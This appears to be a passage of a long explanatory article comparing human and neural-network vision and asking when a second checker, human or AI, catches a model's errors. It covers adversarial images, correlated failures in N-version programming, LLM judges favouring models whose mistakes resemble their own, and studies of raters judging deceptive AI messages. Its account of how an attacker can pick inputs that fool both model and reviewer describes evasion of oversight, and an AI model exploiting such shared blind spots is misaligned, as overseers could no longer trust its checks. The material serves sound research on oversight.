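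Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple features such as colour to rule out unsuitable labels. They chose ten of the patterns and showed each with four labels, one of which was the network's. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. The researchers also tested alternatives that shared the pattern's visible features. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, these were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". With alternatives like these, agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, where chance would give 25%.

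Zhou and Firestone had tried to rule out this explanation by offering the network's second choice as the alternative. But the network was so confident in its first choice that people may not have found the second a close rival. Dujmović and colleagues picked their alternatives by eye, and a different selection would have given a different figure, so neither 28.5% nor 49.8% is the "true" level of agreement. The experiment does show that the features people noticed fitted several categories, whereas the network picked one category from a thousand.

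Agreement between people and the network depended as much on the choice of image as on the choice of labels. For each of the same ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues asked people which of five fooling images looked most and least like the category. New participants agreed with the network well above chance on the best images and below chance on the worst, although the network was more than 99% confident about both. The researchers also made images resembling television static to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18. People agreed with these networks no more often than chance on any of the images.

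Zhou and Firestone conjectured that people will generally see a resemblance to the target if the altered pattern is visible, it works on many systems, and those systems recognise ordinary objects about as well as people do. Dujmović and colleagues came close to testing this with 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People again chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives shared the images' visible features. This counts against the conjecture, although some of the networks, including AlexNet, were less accurate than people.

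Zhou and Firestone accept that people probably didn't recognise most of these objects spontaneously. They distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. A classifier must always choose a label, so its output can't show this difference. Some apparent disagreement between people and networks may therefore come from the limited answers available to the network. That explanation works less well when people confidently see a different object.

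### Images on which two models disagree

The results of the fooling-image experiments depended heavily on which images and labels the researchers chose. Researchers can reduce this dependence by searching automatically for controversial stimuli, which are images made so that two models confidently give them different labels. People then choose between the two labels.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte used this method in *Controversial stimuli* (2019) with networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. When the search produced images that a standard model and a robust one classified differently, people tended to agree with the robust model. When both models were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the image, so their answers revealed little about where they place the boundary between two objects.

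Reznik and colleagues addressed this problem in November 2026 by searching only among images from BigGAN, a program that generates pictures resembling its training photographs. They assigned class A to one model and a different class B to the other, then looked for an image that minimised

−log P₁(A | image) − log P₂(B | image)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities from the two models. The sum approaches zero only when both models are almost certain of their different answers. The search adjusted 130 generator settings, 128 for the picture's general appearance and two for the mix of classes. It tested 22 candidates at a time for up to 500 rounds and needed only the models' outputs, not their gradients.

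The researchers used four robust models (ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L and ViT-B/16) trained to withstand perturbations of up to ε = 4. The eight classes were two kinds of road vehicle, a ship, a plane and four animals. The four models form six pairs, and there are 56 ways to assign two different classes to each pair. With three images for each combination of model pair and class assignment, the total was 1,008 images.

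Sixty people took part online, and ten judged each image. They saw the image with the two labels, didn't know that the labels came from opposing models, and had no time limit. They chose a label and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Model | Agreement with people on images made using that model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 47.3–55.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | 46.7–54.8% |
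| Swin-L | 49.3% | 45.3–53.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6% | 44.5–52.4% |

The majority answer of the other nine people who saw an image predicted an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people were not simply guessing. The models did no better when all ten people gave the same answer, and each still matched them only about half the time.

The four figures in the table had to average 50%. If one model answers "lion" and the other "race car", a person who must choose between those labels agrees with exactly one of them. The two models' rates of agreement therefore add up to 100% on the images made with that pair.

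But one model could still have matched people well. If ConvNeXt-L drew its category boundaries where people do and matched them on 86% of the images made to target it, its three opponents would have averaged about 38%, and the overall average would still have been 50%. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants whose answers followed one model's preferences. That model agreed with the simulated participants 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on images made to target it. In the real experiment, no model was clearly closer to people than its opponents.

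Two models could each agree with people on 99% of ordinary photographs and still score 50% here, because the search looks for the rare images on which the two models disagree. If it finds each model's mistakes equally easily, each model will match people on about half of those images.

Comparing people with models that the search had not targeted gives a better idea of the general gap. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four models on images made with pairs of the other three, agreement rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Another 17 robust models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between two people.

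Much of the disagreement on targeted images was therefore specific to the targeted model, but a 14-percentage-point gap remained without targeting. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because the images tested were all chosen to divide robust models and the other 17 models were trained in similar ways.

A measure that included confidence showed a weak relationship between people's answers and those of the two convolutional models. On this scale, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148 and ResNet-101 scored 0.102. The other two models' scores were not reliably above zero.

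Among the 17 additional models, those that withstood more attacks did not match people's judgments more closely. Robust training does not directly teach a model about images far from its training photographs, and the controversial stimuli did not have to be close to any of those photographs.

### Images that a network treats as the same

An adversarial perturbation changes a network's answer while people still see the same object. Conversely, two images can look completely different to people but produce almost the same response in a network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) called these images model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They borrowed the word from research on colour vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical.

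To make a metamer, the researchers started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until one stage of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a chosen photograph. Each later stage receives only the previous stage's output, so the later responses matched too, and the network gave both images the same label. About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

Metamers matched at an early stage looked much like the original photograph. Those matched at the last stages of standard models often looked like noise, and people identified them with close to chance accuracy. The networks had discarded information that people need to recognise the object. Similarly, people could not recognise the words in sounds that two speech-recognition networks treated as equivalent to clear recordings.

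Metamers from models trained without category labels were still hard for people to recognise. Robust training made metamers easier to recognise, though those from late stages remained harder than ordinary photographs. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not help as much. Among 25 robust models, those that withstood attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

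Robust training penalises a network when its output changes in response to small image changes that people ignore. It has no direct penalty for giving the same output after a large change that people notice, so a network can label every slightly altered photograph of a dog correctly and still label some patterns of noise "dog".

Other networks also usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of standard models. Across many networks and stages, people tended to recognise the metamers that other networks recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network is insensitive to some differences that people and other networks respond to. This fits Reznik and colleagues' finding that models' answers matched people's more often on images not made to target those models.

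Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, produced a similar mismatch by starting from a photograph. The attack had to change the picture by at least a set amount while keeping the network's answer correct. On CIFAR-10, changes averaging about 74 levels per pixel value left the attacked network's accuracy at 100%, while a second network's accuracy fell to 48.5%. Five people who were tested also did worse than the attacked network, but they were too few to measure the gap precisely. Robust training did not prevent the attack.

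### Shape, texture and fine detail

One popular explanation for these differences is that people recognise objects mainly by shape and standard networks mainly by texture. The usual test combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a boat with the texture of a chair. The score counts only the answers that name one of the two objects:

shape bias = number of shape answers / (number of shape answers + number of texture answers)

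According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), people choose the shape about 95% of the time, while standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture on 70% to 80% of trials.

The shape bias score counts only answers that name the shape or the texture. Suppose a network names the shape in 60 pictures out of 1,000, the texture in 40, and something else in the other 900. Its shape bias is 60%, although it recognises neither object in most of the pictures.

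The pictures don't separate shape from texture cleanly. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) notes that the "texture" can include colours, contours and pieces of the original object's outline. It also argues that the icons on the answer buttons may have encouraged people to match shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also found examples in which the texture contained shape information. In the visual anagrams study, erasing the texture from the background was enough to raise the same networks' shape scores.

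These problems make the exact scores unreliable, but they don't show that people and networks weigh shape and texture the same way. Training can also make a network rely more on shape. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), networks trained with guidance from language relied on shape more than ordinary networks did.

A network with a stronger preference for shape does not necessarily categorise images as people do. Feather and colleagues tested two networks trained on pictures with altered textures, a method known to increase reliance on shape. People found these networks' metamers as hard to recognise as those of ordinary networks.

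People and networks may also rely on different levels of detail. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), 14 people tried to recognise objects in photographs covered with noise of different coarseness. Noise interferes most when it is about as coarse as the detail a person is using. The participants relied on a range only one octave wide, so the finest useful detail had twice the spatial frequency of the coarsest. Earlier experiments had found the same range for letters and simple striped patterns.

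Networks often respond to finer detail than people do. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that removing this detail can bring their answers closer to people's. Feather and colleagues did something similar by requiring the metamers they made for a standard AlexNet to be smoother. People recognised more of the smoother metamers than of the original ones, but still fewer than the metamers of a robust AlexNet. Fine detail therefore explains only part of the mismatch.

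### Do they make errors on the same pictures?

If a person and a network use the same features, they should tend to find the same pictures difficult. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) measured this with error consistency, which compares two sets of answers one picture at a time.

The first step is to find the observed agreement: the share of pictures on which both judges are right or both are wrong. The next is to calculate how much agreement to expect by chance if their errors are independent. For judges with accuracies p₁ and p₂, this is

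expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the silhouette experiment, people were right 75% of the time and networks 54% of the time on average. The expected agreement is therefore 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.52. If one person and one network were both right or both wrong on 100 of the 160 pictures, their observed agreement would be 0.625 and κ would be about 0.22. Independent errors would give a κ of 0, and errors on exactly the same pictures would give a κ of 1.

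Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen standard networks and with CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections designed to resemble the primate visual system. These are some of the results for pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture:

| Pair | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
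| Two people | 0.331 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

People and networks made almost independent errors on these pictures, whereas the two networks often failed on the same ones. Adding feedback connections did not make the networks' errors more human-like. Human and network errors were also nearly independent on line drawings, but they overlapped more on silhouettes, especially when the network was accurate on ordinary photographs.

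A low κ is sometimes partly due to unequal accuracy. If one judge is right 75% of the time and the other 54%, exactly one of them must be right on at least 21% of the pictures. Their observed agreement is then at most 0.79, which limits κ to at most 0.56. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low consistency found in 2020 to unequal accuracy.

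The measure also becomes uninformative when a network is almost perfect. Suppose the network makes no errors and a person errs on 5% of the pictures. Their observed and expected agreement are both 0.95, so κ is 0, the same score a network would get if its errors were unrelated to the person's. Small differences in κ may also be due to chance, so *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) focuses on estimating the uncertainty of each value.

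### What has changed with newer models

Models trained on large sets of web images have closed some of the gap. *LAION-C* (2025) tested such models on distorted pictures and found error consistency with people of 0.15 to 0.45. This is well above the near-zero values from 2020, although the pictures were different. The upper end also exceeds the 0.331 between two people in the table above, so no single human level applies to every task.

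People differ widely from one another even on a single task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared 45 vision models with ten people on how they group separate elements of a picture. Error consistency between pairs of people averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A model that differs from one reviewer may therefore closely resemble another.

Vision–language models, which take both images and text, resemble people more on some tasks than on others. *AppCon-Bench* (2026) tests judgements about the appearance of materials. Larger models generally performed better than smaller ones and agreed more with people. People were still more accurate at matching materials, but most of the larger models did as well as people or better on a task without a reference picture.

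*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) examined scene descriptions produced by a decade of models. Recent models missed, misidentified and invented fewer objects than older ones. The main remaining problem was that they sometimes based their descriptions on different parts of the picture than people did. A model can therefore describe a scene correctly without using the evidence a person would use.

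Error consistency doesn't show whether two judges give the same wrong answer. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a car, κ counts this as agreement because both are wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) therefore measured shared wrong answers separately. Some distortions produced similar error consistency but very different rates of shared wrong answers. Vision–language models shared people's wrong answers especially often when the researchers changed a picture's texture or scrambled the positions of its patterns.

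In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) also looked at the direction of errors. A judge might call 6% of bears "dog" but only 2% of dogs "bear", a difference of 4 percentage points. The researchers measured the breadth of such differences (how many pairs of categories had any) and their strength (how large they were in those pairs).

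They compared about 83,000 human answers with those of networks on pictures from 16 categories, distorted in 12 ways.

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: share of category pairs with a directional difference | 71% | 54% |
| Strength: average difference in those pairs | 4.2 points | 14.1 points |

For many pairs of categories, people were slightly more likely to mistake one for the other than the reverse. Networks showed this asymmetry in fewer pairs, but much more strongly. A network might label many different distorted animals as "dog" but rarely mistake a dog for any of them. The category it overused varied with the type of distortion.

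The finding about strength is more secure than the one about breadth. The researchers counted a pair as directional if its two error rates differed at all, so collecting more answers can increase the number of directional pairs. This is apparently why individual people had lower breadth than the combined group. Each person's average strength, however, was still well below that of the standard networks.

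Training on distorted pictures weakened the networks' tendencies to roughly the human level or below, but did not make them as broad as people's. Caglar and colleagues found the same kind of gap when they repeated the analysis on 15 more modern systems. Even the systems that scored best on error consistency, including the vision–language model CLIP, had narrower and more lopsided patterns of confusion than people. The researchers have not yet tested adversarially trained models this way.

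### Sharing features without sharing boundaries

A simple example shows how an attack can influence both a person and a network even though they draw different boundaries. Suppose both distinguish dogs from cats using shape (s) and texture (t). Positive values are dog-like and negative values are cat-like. The person relies more on shape, and the network relies more on texture:

person's score = 3s + t

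network's score = s + 3t

A positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "cat". In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both features are cat-like. If s and t are both −1, both scores are −4 and both judges answer correctly.

An attacker who follows the network's gradient changes texture three times as much as shape. Raising s by 0.5 and t by 1.5 brings the network's score to +1, so the network classifies the image as a dog. The same change raises the person's score from −4 to −1, so the person still sees a cat, but a slightly more dog-like one. A perturbation 1.4 times as large raises the person's score to just above zero, so the person also answers "dog".

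A picture might have a clearly dog-like shape (s = 1) and a clearly cat-like texture (t = −1). The person's score is then +2 and the network's is −2, so they give opposite answers with equal confidence. A search for controversial stimuli looks for pictures like this.

Real networks use far more than two features, and people may not use some of them. But the example explains why successful attacks on people don't contradict Reznik and colleagues' results. A perturbation that pushes people and a network in the same direction shows that they share some features. To find out whether people and the network have the same boundaries, researchers need pictures in which those features conflict.

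Shape and texture rarely conflict in ordinary photographs, because a dog usually has both the shape and the texture of a dog. A network can therefore classify these photographs accurately while weighing the two features very differently from people. Robust training still allows this because it covers only small changes to the same photographs. Reznik and colleagues suggest training networks to model what pictures of each class look like, instead of only how to tell the classes apart. On handwritten digits and small photographs, such networks predicted people's answers better than ordinary classifiers did, but nobody has tested whether their class boundaries are closer to people's on ImageNet, where the pictures are larger and more varied.

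## When does a second checker add protection?

A second checker adds protection only when it is right on cases the model gets wrong. Good overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because a person and a model may find the same cases hard. If an attacker chooses the cases, accuracy on ordinary images is an even poorer guide.

### What multiplying the error rates leaves out

If a model and a reviewer each err on 10% of cases, the share that gets past both is 1% only when their errors are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains what simply multiplying the two rates leaves out, using the example of AI systems that write software and check it for flaws.

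Let b(x) be the chance that the model errs on case x, and let t(x) be the chance that the reviewer misses that error. Assume that, on any single case, the reviewer's slips are independent of the model's. The chance that an error escapes is then b(x) × t(x), and the share of all cases with an escaped error is the average of this product, E[b × t].

The covariance of b and t measures whether they tend to be high on the same cases:

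Cov(b, t) = E[(b − E[b]) × (t − E[t])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[b × t] − E[b] × E[t]. Rearranging,

share that escapes = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The probability that the model makes an error and the reviewer misses it is the product of their two error rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss errors on the cases where the model tends to make them. A review is an independent check if the covariance is zero or negative.

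For example, suppose the decision is yes or no and a fifth of the cases are hard for both the model and the reviewer.

| Cases | Share of all cases | Model errs | Reviewer errs | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Easy | 80% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 10% | 3.25% |

The model and the reviewer each still err on 10% of cases overall, but they both err on 3.25% of cases, compared with the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The reviewer therefore misses about a third of the model's errors, more than the tenth that the reviewer's overall error rate would suggest.

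A different reviewer might err on 2.5% of the hard cases and about 12% of the easy ones. That reviewer's average error rate is also 10%, but only 0.44% of cases would get past both. Two equally accurate reviewers can therefore differ sevenfold in how many errors they let through.

Ghanem proposes measuring this with a coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = share that escapes / (model's error rate × reviewer's miss rate)

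To measure ρ, an organisation would test the reviewer on the model's own errors and on errors from other sources, then divide the first miss rate by the second. A ratio of 1 indicates that the reviewer and the model err independently. The ratio in the table is 3.25.

The ratio is closely related to error consistency (κ). If two judges each err on 10% of cases, chance alone makes them both right or both wrong on 82%. Half of any agreement beyond that consists of shared errors, so

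share on which both err = 1% + κ × (100% − 82%) / 2

In the table, κ is 0.25. That sounds low, but it more than triples the number of shared errors.

Even 3.25% is optimistic, because it counts only the cases where both the model and the reviewer err. They also disagree on 13.5% of cases, and someone has to find out which is right. If the reviewer always overrides the model, the final error rate is the reviewer's 10%, no better than the model's. The second checker reduces errors only if someone examines the disagreements more closely and usually finds the right answer.

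### Programs written separately that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before researchers worried about adversarial images. They hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and using the majority result. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently.

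Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that is unlikely. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

share of inputs on which both fail = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If two checkers find the same inputs hard, the covariance between their failure probabilities equals the variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so even programmers who never communicate will write programs that tend to fail on the same inputs.

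Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails on 26% of tosses instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. Small differences like this matter when failures must be very rare. In one of their hypothetical cases, an average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. Getting the majority's failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent. They had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so the figure of 17 depends on the distribution they chose.

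*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to analyse simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

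Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million tests. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

A program can have a low average failure rate and still be worthless as a check on another program. One program from the University of California, Irvine, failed fewer than one test in 1,000 overall, but its failures included all 323 of the tests that a program from the University of Virginia failed.

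Some of the shared failures came from the same gaps in the programmers' knowledge. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson also suggest that testing may catch one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions, which would leave mostly shared faults. They studied a single small program and concluded that voting may be less reliable than theory predicts, but they did not conclude that it is useless.

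*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests. If the programs failed independently, the expected number would be 115. Many of them made the same mistake. The specification called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

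Voting still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 tests, while groups of three that used the majority answer failed on an average of 131. More than two-thirds of the groups never failed at all. But one bad program accounted for over half of the individual failures, and two sound programs can easily outvote it. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares, and the worst group failed on 419 of the 429 tests.

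*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written solutions to 224 programming problems. Combining five solutions by majority vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

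### When an attacker chooses the cases

All these figures are averages over cases that nobody chose in order to cause a failure. An attacker with a reliable attack submits only images that the model gets wrong, so b(x) is 1 for every one of them and the formula becomes

share that escapes = average of t(x) over the attacker's images

The model no longer contributes any protection. All that matters is how often the reviewer is right about those particular images.

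The covariance is now zero because b is the same for every image. An auditor who calculated ρ from the attacked images alone would get 1, the value for independence, even if the reviewer missed every error. The auditor needs a separate set of errors for comparison, such as photographs with the perturbation flipped and the same wrong label attached by hand.

The reviewer's accuracy depends on the attack. If the attacker in the worked example perturbs easy images too faintly for the reviewer to notice, the reviewer still errs on only 2.5% of them. If the attacker instead collects hard images that the model already gets wrong, the reviewer errs on 40%, so an attacker with no technical skill would do much better than one who computes perturbations. A perturbation that turns easy images into ones the reviewer also gets wrong would be the worst case.

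Attacks on standard models mostly resemble the faint perturbation of an easy image, since people rarely made mistakes when naming a single perturbed picture in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments. Successful attacks on robust models are closer to the worst case. Bartoldson and colleagues' best robust network misclassified 26% of the pictures they attacked, and about 9.5% of the attacked pictures fooled both the network and the average person.

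Under a similar attack, a standard model would have misclassified nearly all the pictures. But if the perturbations had no effect on people, a reviewer would have misjudged only the 3% to 4% that are hard to recognise even when clean. On these rough numbers, the robust model makes about a quarter as many errors as the standard one, but more than twice as many errors get past the reviewer with the robust model.

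That isn't a good reason to prefer standard models. The reviewer would have to correct almost every picture, which few people could do reliably for long. An attacker who knows a person will check the images can also compute a perturbation using a standard and a robust network together, which would probably mislead both the standard model and the person.

A model and a reviewer that rarely make the same mistakes on ordinary images may still both be fooled by an image an attacker chooses. Suppose they err independently, each on 10% of images, except that one image in a thousand always misleads both. In an audit of 10,000 images, they would err together on about 110, compared with the 102 expected if their errors were fully independent. Chance alone typically moves that count by about ten, so the audit would probably miss the shared weakness. An attacker who learned to find or make such images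 would get past both every time. Ghanem points out that attackers look for the exact mistake a defence makes and then reuse it.

### A person or another model?

A second model is cheaper than a human reviewer and doesn't get tired, but it may share more of the first model's errors than a human would. This overlap seems to grow as models improve.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this for language models answering multiple-choice questions. For each question, they calculated the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. To do this, they multiplied the two models' probabilities for each option and added the products. They then averaged the result over all questions and adjusted it for chance, as κ does. Unlike κ, their measure, CAPA, doesn't count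 two different wrong answers as agreement. This matters for a second checker because two different answers show that at least one of them is wrong.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

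They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models resemble one another, so some of the higher scores were deserved, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

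These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study doesn't establish what causes the correlations it found. Another study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Buying the second model from another company therefore doesn't ensure an independent check.

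In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The study attributes this gap to shared errors, but they can't be the whole explanation, because weaker models can also outvote the best one when their errors are unrelated. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so a checker who could recognise the correct answer would nearly always have found it among the models' answers.

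Vision experiments allow a rough comparison between a human checker and a second network. On Geirhos and colleagues' shape-and-texture pictures, κ, which measures how far two checkers' errors coincide beyond chance, was about 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50 and 0.71 between two networks. If each checker erred on 10% of cases and κ stayed the same, 1.6% of cases would get past both the network and the person, compared with 7.4% for two networks. Those networks date from 2020 or earlier, and the pictures were chosen to separate people from networks. With the κ of 0.15 to 0.45 reported for people and newer models, 2.4% to 5.1% of cases would get past both.

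Ghanem expects people to share fewer errors with a model than another model would, because people learn differently and from different data. Ghanem cites the finding that adversarial perturbations affect people only under severe time limits. The 2023 experiments found a bias even without a time limit, but it was far weaker than in networks, so the argument still partly holds. It applies less well to some tasks, however. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions radiologists find hard to diagnose on mammograms are also hard for AI.

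A second checker's value depends on its accuracy as well as its independence from the model. A coin toss is independent of the model, but it would miss half of the model's errors and challenge half of its correct answers. An accurate second model that shares some of the first model's errors could be a better checker than a careless person who shares none.

### When agreement is not confirmation

So far, the reviewer has judged each case without knowing the model's answer, but reviewers often know it and have to decide how much weight to give it. If they reached the same answer themselves, they may take the agreement as confirmation, even when both judgements rest on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect.

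They give an example in which one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their judgements are independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if both flags come from the same smudge on the same X-ray, so that one never appears without the other, the second adds no information and the chance remains 6.5%. A doctor who neglects this correlation will still think it is 83.1%.

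To work out when this makes advice harmful, Amin and colleagues model a person who has to estimate an unknown quantity. The person and the AI system each have some of the available clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h the precision of the person's own clues, and a the precision of the AI's, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. The average squared error of the person's estimate is

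without the AI: 1 / (p + h)

with the AI, treated as independent: 1 / T + 2λa / T², where T = p + h + a

The second term in the lower formula is the penalty for overlap, which includes the harm from counting the shared clues twice. The table shows the result when p and h are both 1 and the person already has 70% of the AI's clues.

| Precision of the AI's clues (a) | Error if the person allows for the overlap | Error if the person ignores it |
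|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.486 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 0.459 | 0.489 |

Someone who allows for the overlap always benefits from the advice, but someone who ignores it does worse with the weaker AI system than with none, because the few new clues don't make up for the double counting. In this model, advice can harm that person only if λ is above one half and the AI's precision is below (p + h) × (2λ − 1), which is 0.8 here.

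The model assumes that people ignore the overlap completely, whereas a real reviewer might allow for some of it. It also describes honest advice about clues that nobody has tampered with. When an attacker alters an image, the reviewer and the image classifier both see the same altered pixels. If a strong perturbation makes both see a dog, their agreement is not evidence that the original photo showed one.

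A reviewer who sees the model's label first may also stop looking carefully. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example accepts the label without checking in 30% of cases. They would then miss 53% of the model's errors instead of 32.5%, and the share of all cases with an uncaught error would rise from 3.25% to 5.3%. Ghanem predicts that a reviewer's errors will overlap more with the model's when the reviewer sees its verdict before recording their own, and proposes testing this by varying the order.

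## How often do people catch a model's errors in practice?

In 2026, researchers gave people and AI models the same questions. People working alone correctly answered a little over a third of the questions that a model got wrong, while people who had help from a model correctly answered only about a fifth. Nobody had altered the material to cause these errors. When researchers did alter medical scans to mislead a network, five specialists asked to spot the altered scans found between 29% and 71% of them.

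### The same questions for people and models

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. Raters judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, or which answers to a question about a culture were true. Three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer. The researchers gave the same items to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

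| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The committee was right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 76% of those that Sonnet got right. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of all items and the committee on 37.5%, so if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13%. Both were wrong on 22.0%, about 1.7 times as many (the coincident-failure ratio).

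These error rates are high because the researchers wanted tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. They rejected any dataset on which a screening model scored 70% or more. A reviewer in an ordinary job would see fewer errors, but we can't tell from the study whether they would catch a larger share of them.

Pooling easy and hard datasets also makes errors coincide more often, but this explains only part of the overlap. On the 3,163 items that the researchers kept for testing, the pooled ratio is about 1.8. Working out the expected overlap separately for each dataset and adding up the results lowers it to about 1.6. The ratio varies widely between tasks:

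| Task | Committee right | Sonnet right | Both wrong | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot refuse this task? | 84.7% | 78.3% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 3.5 |
| Factual questions that need a web search | 80.4% | 81.2% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 2.4 |
| Cultural knowledge | 71.0% | 72.8% | 16.3% | 7.9% | 2.1 |
| Is this AI assistant's message deceptive? | 46.9% | 46.6% | 38.5% | 28.4% | 1.4 |
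| Which of two replies did the user prefer? | 46.1% | 53.4% | 29.6% | 25.1% | 1.2 |

The ratio can't get very high when errors are common. For example, it can't exceed 2 if two judges are each wrong half the time. The low ratio for deceptive messages is therefore not reassuring, especially since neither the committees nor Sonnet did better than chance.

The high ratio for the robot tasks may be partly due to bad labels. If the answer key is wrong, and the people and the model both give the sensible answer, the item counts as a shared error. Shi and colleagues required their datasets to have at least 90% accurate labels, so up to 10% could be wrong. They mention one robot item, about slicing a potato, whose official answer ("refuse") they consider debatable. The true overlap is probably somewhat smaller than reported.

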